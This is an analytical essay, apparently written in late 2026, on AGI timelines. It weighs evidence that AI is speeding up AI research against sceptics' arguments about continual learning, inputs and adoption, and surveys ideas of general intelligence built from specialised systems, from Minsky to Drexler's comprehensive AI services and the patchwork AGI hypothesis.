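If progress has doubled, AI must be making the researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study.

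1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because they find better methods. If only the search for methods speeds up, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress depends on the square root of each. Without extra computing power, making the search two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
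3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher again, at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, although they may be exaggerating, as they may have in the surveys. Cotra's figure of ten depends heavily on the assumption in the second step. If it is roughly right, the automated coder is very close, because a current speed-up of 10x leaves little more than one five-month doubling in the three-number model. Cotra's figure covers all research labour and the model covers only coding, so this is only a rough illustration, but it helps to explain why the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts so abruptly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected a superhuman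 AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

Cotra's third step also contains a reason for doubt. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a constant tenfold speed-up won't keep progress at twice the old rate. AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace, and grow even faster to increase it.

AI also still does only part of a researcher's job. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says its own research now uses an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

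The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose that coding takes 70% of a researcher's time and choosing and judging ideas takes 30%. If AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, the research as a whole becomes only about three times as fast, and even instant coding would make it only 3.3 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI has to take over some of the choosing and judging too.

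### Work that nobody can check quickly

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can recognise success immediately. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Models designed new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

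Epoch AI similarly found that the three measures on which AI progress had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on another test, where models had no outside tools, but it had too little earlier data to be confident.

Those who expect AGI soon can reply that AI is improving at other work too, from a lower starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in fields including self-driving and computer use, though the time horizons themselves differ widely. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for programming but doubles just as quickly, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That is a delay of about two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or three and a half at 196.5 days, and even the longer delay would leave plenty of time before 2036.

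This reply works only if growth is as fast in those fields. METR warned that its data for many of those fields were less robust, and the data came from benchmarks, which have definite scores. Naam's evidence from OpenAI suggests that growth is slower on real work, even in AI research, a field close to programming.

AI has recently solved a series of open problems in mathematics, which suggests that originality is less of an obstacle than Todd had expected, at least where a proof can be checked. Much of AI research is similarly checkable, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves scores. AI might therefore speed up AI research enormously even while its judgment in other fields is still poor, and the faster research might produce better ways of teaching judgment.

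Whether that would be enough depends on what such teaching requires. A program can report within seconds that code has failed, but a lawyer might not discover for ten years that a clause in a lease was a mistake. Faster AI research won't shorten the wait by much if models have to learn from real outcomes like that, but it could if they can learn from the opinions of experienced lawyers, as trainees mostly do.

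## Why do others think AGI is unlikely within ten years?

The ten-year claim, that AGI is less likely than not to exist by the end of 2036, can stand for at least three predictions:

| Prediction for the end of 2036 | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|
| No machine learns as well as a person | A machine that could start an unfamiliar job as a trainee and become competent with about as much practice as a person needs |
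| No machine can do nearly all paid mental work | A machine that outperformed professionals in almost every desk job, however much training it had needed |
| AI has not transformed the economy | An economy growing several times as fast as before, or one in which most desk jobs had disappeared |

A machine that disproved the first prediction would soon disprove the second, because it could learn one desk job after another. But a company might disprove only the second, by collecting enough training data for every desk job without building anything that learns as people do. The third prediction could be right even if the other two were wrong, because a machine can exist for years before most employers use it. An argument for one of these predictions may therefore give little support to the others.

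### Learning on the job

Continual learning means that a system keeps and builds on what it learns during use, without a separate round of training. A new employee who hears on Monday that a client hates phone calls still knows it on Friday, and after a year has picked up hundreds of such details without planned lessons. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and later models work around this mainly by keeping notes.

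The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel long argued that this gap made AGI more distant than AI companies claimed. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he wrote that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them, not because their managers resisted change. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He reasoned that this approach was doomed if a humanlike learner was close, since such a learner could pick up Excel at work. But a company that expected to have one in three years might still pay for the Excel training, because it needs something to sell until then.

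Andrej Karpathy, who helped to lead OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reports that he considered himself five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions. Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that by an "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, which is a high standard. A decade from October 2025 ends more than a year before the deadline for the ten-year claim, although many readers took the interview as a victory for the sceptics.

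Karpathy had also called the work of AI agents "slop". Two months later, according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Karpathy reversed his view and described agents as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". That reversal was about how useful agents are to programmers, so it doesn't show that he has given up his date for AGI.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He changed his forecast without concluding that models can now learn on the job. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects AI to take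 over AI research first, and the faster research to produce the abilities that models still lack.

Some companies already update their models very often. In September 2026 Patel discussed the problem with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. One of them, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten, described Composer, a programming model from Cursor. According to 张's summary of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Cursor tests the latest version every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. This is very fast retraining, but it is some way from one copy of a model learning one company's business.

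O'Neill said that repeatedly updating a model leads to *catastrophic forgetting*. After several hundred small updates, the model begins to lose abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model's numbers very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. At one update every five hours, 300 updates would take about two months, and employers expect people to stay competent for much longer. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so companies start again with a new one. All three researchers expected the time between new models to shrink from months to days and eventually to hours, which would solve the problem in practice.

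In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests an easier solution. He considers continual learning a systems problem, and thinks a model could adapt quickly without changing at all if it had a well-organised record of past work and enough room to read the relevant parts. He expected this to feel like rapid learning by about 2027. Such a record would probably help a model remember that a client hates phone calls, but it might not make the model a good video editor, because editors learn much of their craft by practice and would struggle to write it down.

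The gap is a good reason to doubt that a human-level learner will exist in 2027 or 2028. It is weaker evidence about 2036, because researchers know what is missing and have years to work on it. The gap would probably last that long only if closing it required a fundamentally new method that neither people nor machines found in time. When Patel asked the three why there might have been no explosion of intelligence by 2036, O'Neill said that today's methods might be inadequate and that today's AI might be unable to invent better ones. He gave the example of Alec Radford, who decided at OpenAI to train a model to predict the next word of large amounts of text when DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. Nobody had given Radford a score to improve that would have led to that decision.

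Patel thinks AI research needs fewer such leaps than people suppose. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but he cites an AI researcher, Sholto Douglas, who believes that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. AI has recently done very well in mathematics by connecting existing ideas with great persistence. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the important advances in AI were mostly new combinations, like Douglas's account of the transformer, or new goals, like Radford's.

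### Little data and the physical world

People also learn from far fewer examples than machines do. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, told Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) about a model that could draw a pelican riding a bicycle. When asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept putting the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl drew the second picture at once, though nobody had asked her for one before. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

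A single failure of this kind is poor evidence about what machines will be able to do in ten years, since developers can often fix it in the next version. Astra also needed fewer actions than people in ARC-AGI-3 games it had never seen, which weakens the claim that machines always need more practice. It doesn't refute the claim, because those games are much simpler than a job.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks language models are the wrong approach. Brown University (2026) quotes him in April calling the idea that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS." According to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said again in late November that training on text alone would never produce it. He has often supported this with a calculation. A leading language model trains on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds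 of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain two million bytes a second, the child has received slightly more data than the model through sight alone.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that text provides little information. People who are blind from birth receive far less data than other children, yet they learn to reason and can become lawyers. The amount of visual data therefore can't explain the difference, although touching and moving things might.

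LeCun wants to build *world models*, systems that predict how their surroundings will change after an action. A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several ways of lifting a glass and choose one that doesn't spill the water. He notes that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to pursue the idea, but the results so far are modest. In a talk reported by 김 (2026) in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, an AMI Labs researcher described a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, a rate too low for most factory work.

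Clumsy robots would delay a complete transformation of the economy, but a system could do nearly all paid mental work without handling physical objects. LeCun said in October that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so if machines can do original work in those fields, they may help invent the world models that LeCun considers necessary.

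Many researchers share his doubts about current methods. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current approaches and gave no date, so someone who expected a new method in 2030 and AGI in 2033 would also have answered "unlikely". The figure is therefore not a forecast that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as one.

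### Ten conditions that must all hold

A different argument for doubt is that AGI needs many things to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, entered it in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest asked about AI that could do almost any valuable task as cheaply as a person, or more cheaply. They listed ten conditions and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had already come true:

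| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
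| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.4%. The first five conditions lower it the most. Their probabilities multiply to 1.1%, while the chance of avoiding all five disruptions is 38%.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account, but such probabilities are hard to estimate by intuition. Suppose that five technical conditions each have a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 3%. Now suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each condition has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is now 30%, because the successes tend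 to occur together.

In that example, learning that the first condition had come true should raise the probability of the second from 50% to 82%. If the second also came true, the probability of the third should rise to 89%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's technical estimates instead fall from 60% to 40% to 16%. That could be right if each new obstacle is much harder than the one before, but it could also mean that they underestimated how much one success should raise the probability of the next. They argue that the first AGI can't help to build the chips needed to create it. But earlier systems can help, and AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, although code is much easier to speed up than the construction of a power station.

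The third condition looks the most outdated. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a machine that did an hour of human work for $25,000 would do it for $25 after 2.7 years. Prices may not fall as fast for work harder than any current benchmark, but a 16% chance over two decades now seems much too low.

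The next table shows how different estimates or a different question would affect the product. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the new values are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Change | Probability of everything going right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Raise the chance of a low running cost from 16% to 90% | 2.2% |
| Leave out robots, because the prediction is only about mental work | 3.7% |
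| Leave out the growth in chips and power, because the machine only has to exist | 8.1% |
| Raise the chances of the algorithms and of fast learning to 80% each | 22% |
| Allow ten years for disruptions instead of twenty | 35% |

Two of these changes make the question easier. The original 0.4% is the estimated probability that AI will be able to take over nearly all work, including physical work, so it is weak evidence about whether some laboratory will have a machine that can do the mental part. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described their standard as much higher than an expensive superhuman AGI. Even the last row is below 50%, so someone who accepts every change can still think AGI is unlikely within ten years. But the result is now close enough to 50% that a few more optimistic guesses would push it above.

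### Chips, power, data and money

Progress in AI has depended on rapid growth in investment, which can't continue for ten years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run in 2036 would cost $2.6 trillion, roughly Italy's annual GDP. AI companies' revenue can't keep growing at recent rates either. Wiblin notes that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it was in mid-2026, it would equal the output of the whole world in 2028.

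The shortage of inputs need not slow progress in the next two or three years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of power and chips would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, a run could be two thousand times as large before the end of the decade. The shortage therefore has little bearing on Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in 2028 or 2029. It matters more after 2030, because if AGI hasn't arrived by then and inputs are growing slowly, each further year will bring less progress than a year does now.

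Kaplan mainly argues that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If computing power for training also grows fourfold a year, the two effects multiply to make training 24 times as effective each year, and a thousandfold improvement takes 2.2 years. If computing power stopped growing, better algorithms alone would need 3.9 years.

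That is probably too optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if algorithmic progress slowed by half because computing power stopped growing, the thousandfold improvement would take 7.7 years, which is within the ten-year limit. The argument from inputs is a good reason to expect progress to slow in the 2030s, but not to stop.

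Text is the input most likely to run out first. In 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Patel replies that the quality of data now matters more than the quantity. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and producing synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expert knowledge of other fields.

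This helps with general ability, but less in jobs where nobody writes down the important part of the work. In September 2026, the blogger theahura (2026) suggested in *AI is not a normal technology* that a company could pay enough people to let it record them at work, then add the recordings to its next training run. That might eventually cover nearly every desk job. Chollet would say that the company had bought the skills instead of building a learner, so the first prediction at the start of this section could still be right even if the second were wrong.

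### Good scores and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world at about the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after their owners had replaced one large steam engine with many small motors and rearranged the buildings.

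The American labour market in late 2026 looks normal in this sense. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and the number of people on payrolls fell by 6,000. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers usually lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies chose not to fill because of AI, and it includes layoffs that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

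Because employers respond slowly to new technology, these figures support the third prediction far more than the second. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added a condition to the argument, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

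Ability and adoption are harder to separate than this suggests. A company can hire an accountant without redesigning itself, because the accountant learns how the company works. If a machine could do the same, much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would disappear. When companies have to reorganise everything around a system before it becomes useful, that is some evidence that the system can't yet learn as well as a person, as Patel argued in June 2025. Slow adoption is therefore fairly good evidence of what machines couldn't do in 2025, though only weak evidence of what they will be able to do in 2036.

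Good test scores can hide such weaknesses for a while. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in September that each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dull once they have used it for some time. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect, because models still lack judgment. Millidge feared that AI might excel at every benchmark and still fail to cope in the real world. Wiblin considers the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are unusual, and include a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

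However, examples of what AI can't do quickly become outdated. At the start of 2025, Science News reported that the most advanced agents struggled to order pizza online. Less than two years later, Astra completed most of the tasks on a much harder test of computer use. Schulman, despite his doubts, thinks AI could surpass top human experts at all mental work on a computer in three or four years.

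Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, gives a more specific reason why faster research might not lead to general ability. He agrees that AI will be superhuman at some of the engineering behind AI within a few years, and that it is reasonable to predict that AI will automate much of today's research on training within two or three years. But he expects the result to be cheaper and faster models of the same kind, perhaps with no commercially valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and programming. Progress in many parts of the engineering can be measured with a number, such as the amount of text a chip processes per second, but there is no such measure for sound judgment about a lease. Patel answers that advances in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation,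 and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

Ege Erdil is probably the most useful sceptic to follow, because he has given dates and updated them. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, around 2045. He now works at Google DeepMind, and he debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, about five years earlier than his estimate from 19 months before.

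Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly over the chance of a *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient, without any more chips or real-world data, until a decade of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once machines do the research. If Erdil is right that the process would probably stall, fixing those weaknesses will take more chips, data and human effort, which arrive at an ordinary pace.

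A median of 2040 supports the claim that AGI is unlikely within ten years only if AGI means full automation. A machine could outperform professionals at nearly all mental work and still leave some jobs to people. Erdil could therefore consistently think that full automation is unlikely by 2036 but that AGI, by a less demanding definition, is likely by then.

### Seventy years of wrong predictions

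People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the deadlines have usually passed without it. Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast is one example. Some old predictions are still open. Epoch AI recounts that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated how fast the brain computes, assumed computers would keep improving at their usual rate, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Many people then thought that date absurdly early, but some heads of AI companies now forecast an earlier one.

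Confident predictions about what machines would not do have also failed. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency. Language models then learned from examples, without anyone writing such plans. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI since 2024, so anyone who counts past errors has to include underestimates as well as overestimates.

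A simple formula gives an idea of how much weight the long record of failure deserves. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century method for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts, after *n* failures, at

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as one failed attempt, n is 70, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Cold Takes, a blog by Holden Karnofsky, reports a more careful calculation of this kind, made before ChatGPT was released. It also accounted for the number of researchers in the field and the computing power they had used, and it gave a chance of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

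The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. A year in which a few dozen academics shared a computer involved far less effort than a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If the next ten years contain as much effort as the previous 70, then m is also 70 and the chance rises to 50%. The record of failure is a reason to start from a low probability, around 10%, but it can't outweigh direct evidence about current systems. Counting by calendar years probably makes the starting point too low, because so much of the field's effort has come in the past few years.

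## How could special-purpose systems add up to general intelligence?

General ability might first appear in a collection of systems, none of which has it alone, although most forecasts of AGI are about a single machine. A hospital is somewhat similar, since it can treat almost any illness even though no single doctor there can.

### Minds made of mindless parts

Marvin Minsky thought that human minds were collections of this kind. In the early 1970s he and Seymour Papert worked on the theory while he was trying to get a computer with a camera and a robotic arm to build things from children's blocks. Even that task takes many separate abilities, such as finding a block, grasping it and letting go at the right moment. Minsky later called the project his biggest source of ideas for his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*.

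In the book, a mind consists of a great many simple processes, which Minsky called agents. They are far simpler than the AI agents that now write software. None of them can think, but they work in different ways on different things, and together they produce everything a mind can do. Minsky thought intelligence gets its power from the variety of these processes, not from "any single, perfect principle".

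His complaint in 2000 about AI's "dumb specialists" is consistent with his theory that a mind consists of dumb specialists. The specialists in a mind work together, whereas a chess program and a medical diagnosis program did not. The book offers ideas about how minds work, but no method for connecting such programs.

### Many small pieces or a few deep insights

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Much of their disagreement was about the relative importance of *architecture*, the overall design of a mind, and *content*, the mass of small, separable things in it, such as facts, skills and habits of attention. Hanson thought content mattered most, so he expected AI to improve as many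 developers added pieces and shared them. Yudkowsky expected much more from a few deep insights into architecture.

Hanson pointed out that 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together make it about a million times as effective. He didn't think even that gain would let one project overtake everyone else, and he saw no evidence that so many powerful insights remained to be found.

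Yudkowsky's best evidence was that four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, even though each has a brain about a quarter the volume of a human's. If the members of a group all lack something essential, adding more members won't supply it. Hanson (2011) replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the main human advantage was culture, which let people accumulate discoveries. He argued that language made this possible, and that culture brought only small benefits until there was enough of it. If he is right, much of what looks like individual human intelligence belongs to a group, and four chimpanzees fall short partly because they can't tell one another what they know.

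Hanson has kept to this view. Open Philanthropy (2016) records him arguing that the brain has many different modules, so improving one does little for the whole. For example, if a task took equal time in each of 50 modules, making one instantaneous would save only 2% of the time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he described intelligence as having many tools that are not fully general. He compared its progress to that of locomotives, which improved through many small changes and a few larger ones.

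Language models don't fit either prediction neatly. Their knowledge comes from huge amounts of text, as someone who emphasized content would expect, but developers didn't have to engineer each skill separately. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* raises this second point against Hanson, and remembers his model as one in which deep learning couldn't have worked.

Even if Hanson is right that intelligence needs many pieces, those pieces could all be inside one model. The claim that they might remain separate systems needs a further argument.

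### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky had chaired, supplied such an argument. Drexler (2018) outlined it in a talk called *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Drexler (2019) expanded it into a long report with the same title. It has five steps:

1. AI systems are products. Researchers and engineers design, train, test and upgrade them.
2. Each product does a bounded task, which Drexler calls a *service*. A translation service takes in text, returns it in another language and stops. It may need to know a lot of chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, but all it does is translate.
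3. Developing AI also consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take them over. In 2018 Drexler could already point to AI systems that designed neural networks better than people did.
4. As AI takes over more of the development, it can produce new services when people need them.
5. A collection that can perform all its existing services and also make the missing ones has general ability, even if every service in it is narrow.

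Drexler calls such a collection *comprehensive AI services*, and says that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. He forecast that very capable services covering nearly everything would, or easily could, come before a single superintelligent agent, and that by then such an agent would add little of value. This forecast doesn't depend on his claims about safety.

The third step has held up well, since AI now does much of the coding at AI companies and some of the research. The fifth step relies on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to learn would still be an expert. In Drexler's model, the development process does the learning, while a service only has to be competent.

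This offers a way around the problem of continual learning. A self-driving car doesn't have to learn from its own mistakes if its maker collects the experience of every car and sends out better software. However, pooled learning is less useful for things that matter to only one customer. A company that collects experience from a million offices will learn to write better invoices, but it may never adjust its service for one client who dislikes phone calls.

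### Finding the right service

Someone with a task has to find the service that can do it. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a floor on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, and a broader service is a larger tile. Gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet.

Software can measure distances on this floor by turning each task and each service into a list of numbers. A common measure is cosine similarity:

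similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

- a is the list for the task and b is the list for the service.
- |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and |b| is the same for b.
- A result of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Unrelated lists usually give a result near 0.

Real systems learn these lists from data, and each list contains tens to thousands of numbers. With three invented numbers, for language, law and images, a request to translate a French lease might be (0.8, 0.6, 0):

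| Service | Its numbers | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Legal translator | (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0.99 |
| General translator | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Contract checker | (0.2, 1, 0) | 0.75 |
| Photo labeller | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The legal translator gets the job. If it didn't exist, the general translator might be good enough, or a development service might give it extra training on leases. That training would mean a long wait and a large bill for the first customer, but not for later ones.

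The search is easy. Drexler cites software that could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million candidates in milliseconds on a single processor. Describing the task correctly is harder. Someone who asks for a translation of a lease may really want to know whether they can move out in June, and that need can't be included in a numerical description of the task unless something has understood the person's situation.

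### What language models changed

Drexler wrote in his report that it was difficult to imagine what a single system that generalised across all human knowledge could mean. OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month later. When Drexler reviewed his forecasts in 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

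Even so, he thought his model fitted the new situation quite well. He argued that general ability makes it easier to specialise. Companies adapt a general model to a particular job with instructions or extra training, which can make it cheaper and more reliable.

This is a fair description of how many companies use AI, but it reverses the order of events in the 2019 version, where narrow services accumulate until the whole collection is general. If most services are adaptations of one broad model, much of the generality existed before the services did. The collection may still be able to do things that the model can't, but combining services no longer explains its breadth.

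### Patchwork AGI

A newer version of the idea starts from language-model agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general ability may first appear in a coordinated group of agents, none of which is AGI alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. By AGI they mean a system that can perform any task people can routinely perform, which is close to Shane Legg's minimal AGI. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the hypothesis and describes general ability as a property of the network of interactions among agents, not of any single agent.

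Unlike Drexler's services, which come out of a development process, a patchwork AGI could form without anyone planning it, as agents from different companies found one another and traded work. When an agent received a task it couldn't do well, it would pass it to one with more skill or better tools, or split it among several.

The agents would differ partly because of their harnesses. A harness that forces a model to follow accounting rules will improve the model's accounting, but may make it worse at everything else. Companies that each build a harness for their own trade will therefore produce agents with complementary skills, even if they start from similar models.

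The agents also need a way to communicate. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought this was a serious obstacle, because two AIs that each learned what an apple was would store the idea in different forms. Hanson replied that commercial developers try much harder than researchers to share standards. Developments since then support Hanson's view. The Model Context Protocol gives models a common way to connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. Language-model agents can also write to one another in English.

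Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a report on a company's finances:

1. Agent A receives the request and decides what the report needs.
2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
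5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

By assumption, none of the four agents could produce the report alone. A current general-purpose model with a search engine and a program for running code probably could, so the example shows how a group can gain an ability its members lack, but not that the task requires a group. The group also depends heavily on Agent A. If Agent C mistakes thousands of dollars for millions, Agent D will calculate the trends from the wrong figures, and Agent A has to notice that the earnings are implausibly high for a small bakery.

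Before calling the group an AGI, Tomašev and colleagues would look for it to routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental abilities, so one report wouldn't be enough. They think there may be no clear moment when this happens. Ability might build up slowly, or it might jump when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work.

People might also fill some of the gaps. If the agents set the goals and hire a person only for a narrow job, such as inspecting a roof, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the group a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. That label becomes less meaningful as people do more of the thinking, since a group of humans with a chatbot can already do anything humans can.

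### Why pay for a specialist?

Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to form mainly because of cost. The best general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Suppose, with invented prices, that a company has 1,000 tasks a day. Specialists can do 900 of them for 5 cents each, a leading general model can do all of them, and choosing where to send each task costs 1 cent:

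| Price of the general model per task | General model for everything | Specialists where possible |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1,000 | $155 |
| $0.08 | $80 | $63 |

At the higher price, the company saves 84% by using specialists. The saving falls to about 21% at the lower price, which is roughly what a year of decline would produce at the 13-fold rate that Epoch AI measured. Specialists would probably get cheaper too, which would restore some of the saving. But if connecting agents remains difficult or expensive, few companies will bother, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that this would delay the whole process.

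The argument from cost explains why groups of agents would exist, but not why a group would become AGI before any single model did. In the example, the general model can do every task, so the specialists make the group cheaper but not more capable. A group could become AGI first only if its members could make up for each other's weaknesses.

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models were limited to software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models can now complete about half of the tasks that take a person a week. As developers remove weaknesses from a single model, the rest of the group has less to add, so the hypothesis depends partly on whether coordination improves faster than individual models do.

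### Experts inside a model, tools and copies

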